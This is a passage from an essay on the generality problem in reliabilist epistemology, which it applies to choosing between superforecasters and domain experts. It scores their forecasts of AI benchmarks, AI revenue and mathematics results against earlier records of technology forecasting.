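A type is homogeneous if no feature is relevant to it in this way, and the type that counts for a belief is the broadest homogeneous one it belongs to. Choosing the broadest type is supposed to exclude irrelevant details, such as the day being a Wednesday, and requiring homogeneity is supposed to prevent the no-distinction problem.

Lena, the invented forecaster, was right in 72% of her extrapolations overall, but only 4 times out of 10 on public opinion. So the topic is statistically relevant, "Lena's extrapolations" is not homogeneous, and a new extrapolation about an opinion poll belongs in the narrower type. Most people would want this result.

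The narrowing does not stop there. Four of those ten forecasts were right, and the class of extrapolations about polls that were right has a success rate of 100%. That differs from 40%, so the type with ten members is not homogeneous either. Dutant and Olsson prove that this happens to every type with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, because the class of its successes has a rate of 1, which makes success itself a relevant feature. The only homogeneous types are therefore perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Beebe's first step does not help, because if all members of a type share a problem, a procedure and an architecture, so do the members of any part of it.

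For the Olympiad forecast, the rule picks either no type or one with a success rate of zero, because the belief was false. Under this rule, everyone who expected AI to miss gold, including Christiano, is unreliable, while anyone who expected gold because of a coin toss is perfectly reliable.

Dutant and Olsson consider a version that ignores small differences, in which a feature is relevant only if it changes the success rate by some minimum amount. The proof still works for any minimum below 50 percentage points. If a type's success rate is 50% or less, its successes taken alone have a rate of 100%, which is at least 50 points higher, and if the rate is above 50%, its failures taken alone have a rate of 0%, which is more than 50 points lower. Lena's rate is 40%, so the rate for her four successes taken alone is 60 points higher.

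Small records create a related difficulty. If we sort Lena's ten forecasts about polls by the day of the week, the two groups will have different success rates unless they happen to split five and five, with two right in each half. Wednesdays will therefore look relevant after all. Beebe means real probabilities, not observed frequencies, which meets the objection in theory, but the planner has only the frequencies.

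A more promising repair comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose treatment of probability Beebe adapted. Salmon allowed only divisions that one can make without referring to the outcome, which rules out "the forecasts that were right". Dutant and Olsson reply with the example of a man who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. His method is terrible, but he is usually right near maples, and one can pick out the cases near maples without referring to whether his belief is true. Similarly, a forecaster might answer yes whenever anyone asks if AI will reach some milestone soon. She will nearly always be right about milestones that a company is privately close to reaching, so the repaired rule would count her as highly reliable on those.

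Dutant and Olsson argue that the rule measures how probable it is that this belief is true in these circumstances, which can be high even when the method is bad. A planner who cared only about the Olympiad might find that probability useful. It would not help in choosing a forecaster, because it is high due to the circumstances rather than the forecaster's method.

Samuel Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem* (2017), tries to save the approach by further restricting the permitted divisions. A narrower type counts only if its members solve a narrower problem, use a narrower procedure or have a narrower kind of mind than the members of the wider type. "Extrapolations that were right" fails this test, because nothing about the problem, the procedure or the mind distinguishes them from the wrong ones. If a type contains three true beliefs and two false ones, and no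 permitted division separates them, all five have a reliability of 60%. For the Olympiad, Kampa's rule might select the type "dating a technical milestone from past frequencies and recent news". The date of the contest would not justify giving the forecast its own type.

Kampa considers the worry that his restriction ignores the environment. Seeing in good light is more reliable than seeing in fog, yet both may involve the same procedure. He answers that the problem being solved depends partly on the inputs, which depend on the surroundings, so good light can define a narrower problem. This lets forecasts about AI and forecasts about battery prices belong to different types, because they use different news as inputs. But "what people knew about AI on 31 October 2022" is an even narrower input, and it is hard to see what would stop the narrowing before a type had only one member. Kampa would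 say that even that type is repeatable, since another mind could in principle solve the same problem in the same way. That answers the single-case problem as Alston does, but it leaves the planner with the same lack of data. Tolly (2019) also rejects Kampa's version in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

### Everyday categories

All the rules so far ask an expert to find the right type. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, thinks that ordinary people find it without help. Conee and Feldman expect people to agree about whether a belief is justified but to disagree about whether the process was reliable, because in most conversations nobody has mentioned a type. To test this, Olsson proposes showing two groups about twenty film clips of people forming beliefs, such as a woman looking at a tree in broad daylight. One group would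 judge whether each belief was justified, and the other whether the person formed it reliably. Olsson predicts that people within each group will mostly agree and that the two groups' answers will match.

Olsson bases his rule on research by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues in the 1970s on how people classify things. People shown a chair tend to call it a chair, and seldom furniture or a kitchen chair. They can infer hardly anything about an object from the word "furniture", whereas "chair" implies legs, a seat and something to sit on, and "kitchen chair" adds almost nothing. The middle level gives the most information for the least effort. Olsson's rule is that the relevant type is the widest category to which people attach a cluster of such attributes. If reliability is the only attribute that matters, the relevant type is the widest category that people regard as either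 reliable or unreliable. Wilma therefore counts as "seeing a tree", and people consider seeing reliable.

In 2011 Olsson had no experiments to cite and concluded that philosophical argument alone could not settle the matter. In experiments Martin Jönsson published in 2013, people who freely named ways of forming beliefs tended to use a middle level of generality, and their ratings of how reliable those types were closely matched their judgements about justification.

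People would probably call the Olympiad forecast "predicting" or, less charitably, "guessing". If they regard predictions about technology as unreliable on the whole, the rule uses no narrower category, and Christiano, the superforecasters and the bored participant all receive the same verdict. Everyday categories seem to work best for everyday activities, because people have had a lifetime to learn the difference between seeing and guessing, but few have any reason to distinguish two ways of forecasting a benchmark.

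Goldman raised a further objection in correspondence with Olsson. John sees a person and believes that it is Susan. Seeing is reliable, but something partly blocks his view, and seeing a partly hidden person is unreliable. However, the obstacle hides only her body and leaves her face visible, and seeing a person in that way is reliable. Each narrower description reverses the verdict, much as changing the class of questions changed whether Ruth or Omar counted as the expert. Olsson expects such reversals to be uncommon because the mind can more easily store categories whose members inherit the attributes of the wider category. That may hold for categories such as chairs, but a person's success on AI questions can easily rise and fall as the class of questions narrows.

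Olsson points out that reliabilism is an analysis of what justification is, and that its defenders do not usually offer it as a method for finding out who has it. Feldman accepted in 1985 that a solution to the generality problem need not be practical. A rule could therefore solve the problem and still not help a planner choose between superforecasters and domain experts.

### The evaluator's context

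Mark Heller argued in 1995 that the demand for a fixed principle is unreasonable. People often apply the ordinary word "reliable" to things that belong to many types, and they understand one another well enough because, Heller says, the speaker's context determines which type is meant. Conee and Feldman turn this into an exact rule. When a speaker says that someone knows or is justified in believing *p*, the relevant type is whichever one the speaker's context assigns to the phrase "the process leading to the belief that *p*".

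This is the only rule that can give different types for the same forecast without anyone being mistaken. If a laboratory's managers are discussing which benchmark to expect next and someone calls the superforecasters unreliable, the type is probably "forecasts of AI benchmarks". In a foreign ministry that hires forecasters for many kinds of questions, the Olympiad miss would be one result among hundreds, and the natural type would be "short-range forecasts on world events".

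Conee and Feldman accept that context sometimes picks out the relevant type. In their example, Jones says he has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying and then turning the key. Only the first two usually work. If he then jump-starts the car and says the process was reliable, his listeners know which type he means. But normally nobody has listed the options. When Jones says that Smith knows there is a maple outside, he may have no type in mind, although what he says is clearly true.

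They add that the speaker can be wrong about what happened. Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a very brief glimpse in bad light and concludes that Smith doesn't know what it is. In fact, Smith recognised its song. The type Jones has in mind is unreliable, but Smith's belief does not belong to it. A critic who assumed that Christiano had extended a trend, when he had worked through past problems, would make the same mistake as Jones.

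Heller's defenders can reasonably answer the bird example by saying that context determines which type is relevant only among types the process really belongs to. The maple example is harder to answer, but it matters less for forecasting than for ordinary conversation, because people who compare forecasters usually have a decision to make and can say what it is.

A flexible rule is also easy to abuse. Frederick Schmitt proposed five constraints on relevant types, such as that they be noticeable and familiar from everyday psychology, with no fixed order of importance. Conee and Feldman object that he weights them differently from case to case to get the result he wants, and that the same method could make justification depend on how far the cause of the belief is from the centre of the earth. The same objection applies to the context rule unless the person using it states the purpose before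 looking at the scores.

### From beliefs to people, and Bishop's argument

Most of these rules classify ways of forming a belief, so they don't determine a person's domain. Those of Alston, Beebe, Lyons, Miracchi and Kampa all classify what happens in a mind, and none offers a way to decide whether an AI researcher's record should include questions about energy. Rules that pair a belief's content with its evidence do consider the subject, but only that of the one belief and, in Tolly's version, its neighbours. The idea of a class that no relevant feature divides could apply to questions as easily as to beliefs. It would then be an answer to the older reference class problem in probability theory, which Hans Reichenbach and later Alan Hájek discussed. Olsson's categories could in principle apply to subjects too, since Rosch's research began with objects. Heller's rule needs the least adaptation,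 because people call forecasters reliable as readily as they do processes.

Some reliabilists conclude that they need no rule. Klemens Kappel argued in 2006 that no facts determine a relevant type and that reliabilism can survive this. Tolly's *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem* (2017) defends answering the objection without a theory of relevant types. Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that everyone faces the problem, because any plausible theory must allow that a person can justify a belief by knowing that she reached it in a highly reliable way. In one of his examples, Sandra uses a model that predicts heart attacks and has learned from experts that it is reliable. But her reasoning also belongs to countless other types, with other success rates. Anyone who thinks the model's reliability settles whether her belief is justified, reliabilist or not, must explain why it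 does.

Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that some theories do not need to select a type, and uses evidentialism to show how such a theory can account for the justification in Bishop's examples. For an evidentialist, presumably, Sandra's belief is justified because her total evidence supports it, and the model's success rate is part of that evidence. A reliabilist cannot say this, because reliabilism holds that justification consists in the success rate of the relevant type.

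Conee may well be right about the theories, but Bishop's argument would still describe the planner's position. A planner who trusts the superforecasters because their forecasts have usually been good reasons exactly as Sandra does. An evidentialist planner need not declare one class of questions to be the relevant one, but would have to judge how strongly a record on each class supports a forecast about AI, which requires the scores.

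## Scoring the same forecasters on AI benchmarks, other AI questions and everything else

The planner's best evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions in the same months. The organisers put 172 questions to 169 people, and by 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the questions. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. Anyone can sort them in different ways and check whether the same group is more accurate each time.

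### One tournament, several rankings

Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants differed little in accuracy. The most accurate group led the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread, and if they follow a bell curve, a lead of 0.18 moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The institute could not distinguish this lead from chance. Both groups could clearly forecast, though, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

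The results look quite different on the AI benchmark questions. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the result AI systems later achieved.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
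| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but their forecasts were still poor. If we treat each result as an event that either happens or doesn't, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, while someone who said 50% every time would get 0.25. The comparison with 50% is a little harsh because the events were chosen in hindsight, but it is hard to call either group reliable about benchmarks on this record.

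The superforecasters came closer than the domain experts on green technology. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

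| Question type | Questions | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every subject | 38 | Level with superforecasters | Level with experts | Neither |
| AI benchmarks | 4 | 24.6% on what happened | 9.7% on what happened | Domain experts |
| Green technology (the two results the institute highlights) | 2 | Hydrogen $4.00 too cheap; capture 60 times too high | Hydrogen $3.00 too cheap; capture 32 times too high | Superforecasters |

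The experts' lead on AI disappears in the top row partly because it is based on only four of the 38 questions. If the experts had beaten the superforecasters by one standard deviation on those four and tied on the other 34, their average lead across all 38 would be 4/38, or 0.11 standard deviations. That is smaller than the gap the institute attributed to chance.

The expert score also mixes AI researchers' forecasts about AI with climate specialists' forecasts about hydrogen, because the institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own fields. A planner who wants to know how well AI researchers forecast therefore learns little from it.

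In all six cases in the tables, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. That tendency makes forecasts more accurate when a technology falls short of expectations than when it exceeds them, which fits Lyons's view that a process is reliable only relative to an environment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster explains why his forecast for the spread of driverless taxis was lower than the average expert's. He gives more weight to regulation and physical barriers, and compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. This is a good reason to expect new technology to spread slowly, but a poor reason to expect slow gains on a benchmark, because a model can score higher without regulatory approval.

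The tournament (XPT) offers less evidence on AI questions other than benchmarks. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares participants' figures for spending on AI training with estimates by Epoch AI. The experts and Epoch AI both put the spending at $60 million, and the superforecasters put it at $35 million. For annual growth in spending, the superforecasters gave a range of 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%, both far below Epoch AI's 34% to 91%. But Epoch AI's figures are themselves estimates, and about a third of the experts specialised neither in AI nor in catastrophic risks generally.

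### Four results or one surprise

The ratios in the first table measure how much better the experts' forecasts fit what happened. If the four results were independent, the ratios can be multiplied to give about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). A planner who initially considered the two groups' views of AI progress equally likely would then favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1.

The results were almost certainly not independent. Suppose each group imagined only two futures, a fast one in which AI reaches all four marks and a slow one in which it reaches none. Suppose the experts gave the fast future a 25% chance and the superforecasters gave it 10%, roughly their averages. The four results are then a single event, and the experts' advantage is 0.25/0.10, or 2.5. Treating them as four independent results would give 2.5⁴, or 39.

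The result changes little if the two futures are less extreme. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching each mark in the fast future and a 5% chance in the slow one. To keep the same averages, the experts must give the fast future a probability of about 36%, and the superforecasters about 9%. The chance that AI reaches all four marks is then about 4.7% for the experts and 1.2% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 4.

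The real figure is probably nearer to 4 than to 65. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are all written tests, and rapid improvement in large language models raised scores on all three, so they could count as one surprise. The Olympiad could count as a second, since its result depended partly on that year's problems. Multiplying a typical ratio of 2.6 for the three written tests by the Olympiad's 3.7 gives about 10. That is still a good reason to prefer the experts on benchmarks, though how much four questions should count against a record of hundreds is a separate problem.

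Contests with other participants help to show whether the superforecasters' error was a habit. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The superforecasters, from the forecasting company Hypermind, underestimated it most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities came closest to how often the predicted outcomes occurred.

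Steinhardt's contest covers some of the same years and the same benchmark as the tournament, so using both as evidence partly counts the same surprise twice. But by the contest's second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. That second miss, after a year of feedback, is more worrying than a forgivable failure to predict a sudden jump in scores.

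In older records, the direction of the error depends on the type of question. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that in an earlier Metaculus prize tournament on AI progress, the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The analysis also describes an earlier study, which found that Metaculus forecasts about AI were better than chance but worse than the site's average over all questions. The broad type "a Metaculus forecast" therefore has a better record than the narrower type "a Metaculus forecast about AI".

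AI researchers have not always underestimated AI progress. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with what AI could do six years later and concluded that, overall, they were about right. The researchers' record on milestones up to 2022 was therefore a misleading guide to how well the same community would forecast AI's progress on the harder mathematics that followed.

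### Rules that beat the forecasters

Over the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters were less accurate than two rules that involve no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The participants' median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

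The no-change rule beat both the superforecasters and the experts across all subjects, but it comes last on AI benchmarks. Taken literally, it would have kept the best MATH score at its 2022 level and given no chance of an Olympiad gold. It would have assigned a probability of about zero to each of the four results, for a Brier score of about 1, the worst possible. The superforecasters scored 0.82 and the experts 0.58.

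It is harder to say whether the trend rule would have won on AI, because one has to choose how to draw the trend. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, it has gained two points and also doubled. After four more years, adding two points a year gives 12%, and doubling each year gives 64%. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, made a mistake of this sort. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says he had not fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size, on the scale that matters, as a jump from 10% to 20%. His early forecasts also fell halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress stayed on the faster one.

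The 2025 AI Digest survey allows a direct test of the no-change rule, because Epoch AI gives each quantity's value at the start of the year.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
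| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was more accurate than the no-change rule on all five benchmarks and on revenue. The margin was narrow only on SWE-Bench Verified, where the forecast was 7 points too high and the starting value was 9 points too low. The rule was more accurate only on public concern, which the forecasters put at three times its actual level. Revenue was about twice what they expected. They therefore made large errors in opposite directions on two questions about AI's effects, in a year when they did well on most benchmarks.

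The 421 forecasters mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, the group overestimated only public concern and one of the benchmarks. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

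The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.49, so the Brier score is 0.26, marginally worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, lapsed because OpenAI dropped that category. Epoch AI thinks that respondents underestimated how much a model could help a person with only basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

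These figures are all medians, so they do not show that a typical respondent judged benchmarks better than the tournament's experts did. The respondents also forecast later, and by the end of 2024 they had seen two years of rapid gains that the experts could not have seen in October 2022.

### A panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison between groups with far more participants. It describes a monthly survey, known as LEAP, that asks the same questions of superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. In the first three rounds, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed the experts usually expected more progress.

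Most of the panel's questions concern 2027, 2030 or later, but AI has already surpassed several of the forecasts. The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the best score reached 94% by September 2026. The experts were closer than the public, but their forecast was still too low, with more than three years to go. The result supports the forecasts of the roughly 23% of experts who expected at least 90% by 2030.

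In late 2025 the panel forecast AI scores on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A comment beneath the report points out that the hardest part had only 15 problems. Four models had each solved one when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% is about two problems, and each problem is worth almost seven points. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but reaching their 2030 figure about five years early looks less dramatic given that GPT-5.2 solved only about three more problems than they had forecast for 2026.

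By the spring of 2026 the gap between superforecasters and experts had closed on at least one measure of capability. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast, and the other two forecasts were less than half an hour above it with seven months left.

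The superforecasters expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Going from just over three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so the superforecasters' date looks the most plausible of the three, and even that may be late. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.39, and the experts' by 0.20. That larger shift does not make the superforecasters right about 2040, but it does mean that the slow benchmark progress they predicted in 2022 is an imperfect guide to how they forecast now.

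Of the groups on the panel, the superforecasters also had the earliest median estimate of when forecasting systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark for such systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives that median as 2028. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that by July 2026 the best forecasting systems were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. If that counts as matching superforecasters, the superforecasters' estimate was about two years too late, but still closer than any other group's.

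Superforecasters are arguably the domain experts on the ForecastBench question. Many of them noticed that the benchmark's human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while developers could keep entering new systems, and they thought this made an early win for AI more likely. An AI researcher would have had less reason to notice this. The result fits the idea that inside knowledge helps with AI questions, but the relevant knowledge here was about forecasting.

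Forecasters are still weak at predicting AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd is on the panel himself, and his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high. But he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared.

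The panel's forecasts of AI use at work show how an inaccurate starting figure can make forecasters' judgement look poor. Todd says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown panelists a historical figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4.1%. Someone who started from 2% and forecast a doubling overestimated the growth but still underestimated the level. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had the same problem with revenue, because the $4.7 billion figure they saw was out of date. A forecaster's record on questions about AI's economic effects therefore partly reflects the quality of the data the organisers supplied.

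### The mathematics questions of autumn 2026

The largest misses were in mathematics. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes for solving the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), carried out in August and September, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI system seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years.

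If the solution holds up and the question depends only on the mathematics, a forecast of 10% by 2027 earns a penalty of 0.81. That is a bad score, but it does not help the planner choose between groups, because the experts, the superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. The experts' probability was about the same as the superforecasters', whereas for the Olympiad it was 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

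The question does separate individual forecasters. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, which would give them a penalty of at most 0.25. Another quarter gave 10% or less, for a penalty of at least 0.81. The more confident forecasters often mentioned a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that its team, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems. Many of the sceptics argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Some also noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If the question requires the award, a proof from September 2026 comes too late for 2027, and those sceptics could still be right about that date even if they misjudged what AI could do.

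Other forecasts gave much later dates. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035. That question is stricter, since the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. Only 17 people had answered it. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

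Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of very few people who predicted progress of this kind, which he did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but that is one prediction, and a planner would want to see how his others turned out before trusting the next.

By contrast, the AI Digest respondents had been almost exactly right about the FrontierMath score for 2025. Both questions concern how well AI does mathematics, but a benchmark score has a history that forecasters can extend, while a solution to a famous open problem has hardly any. Someone with an excellent record on mathematics benchmarks therefore had little to go on when asked about research, even though "AI and mathematics" might seem a narrow enough type.

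### Company leaders and the "AI 2027" scenario

The leaders of AI companies rarely answer the questions that panels ask, but they make many public predictions, and Todd ranks them near the top for accuracy. In his comparison covering the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

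Forecasters did worse in a strict count of deadlines met. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known public predictions about AI. Five had reached a verdict by September 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true on time. The misses include three by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site is anonymous and picks the most prominent claims, so these five cases are weak evidence of how well company leaders forecast in general.

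Todd's scoring differs from the ledger's mainly in how it treats events that happen later than forecast. The ledger scores yes-or-no questions with deadlines, so a forecast gets the same penalty whether the event comes three months late or never. Todd measures the delay, so a forecast that is three months off counts as nearly right. Todd's method suits a planner who has to prepare for something and can accept being ready early, while the ledger's suits someone who has to decide by a fixed date whether to rely on it. But a rule of thumb that triples the stated time is generous to forecasters, because few predictions about a fast-moving technology would fail it.

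In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence. The group later graded its own predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the speed the scenario described. At that rate, a change the scenario placed a year away would take about 18 months. The group's provisional figure in July 2026 was 75%. Todd puts the pace at between 70% and 90%, and considers the scenario's record one of the most accurate available.

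The scenario's forecasts were more aggressive than almost anyone else's, but they were too low on revenue. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted companies would. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, when the scenario had the largest company at $38 billion.

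Lifland and Kokotajlo's headline figure depends on how they group their predictions. They sorted the predictions into categories, such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and averaged across the categories, which gave a pace of 58% to 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They think the figure by category is the better guide, because otherwise the subject with the most predictions would dominate the result.

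## Technology forecasting as the reference class

AI forecasters have short records. The 2022 tournament has 38 resolved questions, and most of the scored AI surveys covered only the next year or so. Technology forecasting, the widest of the three classes, has well over a thousand scored forecasts, many of them for 20 or 30 years ahead, so a planner thinking about the 2030s has good reason to consult that record.

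### Hit rates since 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported how eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

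Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that 45% is hard to judge because nobody has a set of rival forecasts from 1967 about the same innovations. He still thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The futurist Andy Hines later went through the list himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% had come close, so the panel does not seem to have been unusually harsh.

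Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, collected forecasts on a larger scale, with about 300 in their first study. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, report that of the nine attributes they examined, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and longer ones 14%. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen at all.

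Mullins extended the work in 2012 for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that forecasts were more accurate when they had shorter horizons or used numerical trends. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, but the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

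*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) checked 435 forecasts of ten years or more from reports chosen by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which also covered subjects such as population and the economy. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic ones 18%. This time accuracy did not fall with the horizon, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Both studies defined success the same way, so the choice of documents probably explains much of the gap between these rates and the earlier 14%.

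The choice of documents also affects the comparison of methods. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert opinion 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation. Among the numerical forecasts, those in a NASA report succeeded 68% of the time and those in a United Nations report on agriculture 20%.

Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but her data do not support this for expert opinion. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time once she had removed outliers, and she estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. She tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass that test without being better than guessing.

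In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found much higher accuracy. They took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average was 0.76. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles, 0.65.

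### What counts as a hit

| Study | Forecasts scored | Years ahead | What counts as a hit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 | Eight judges give an average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
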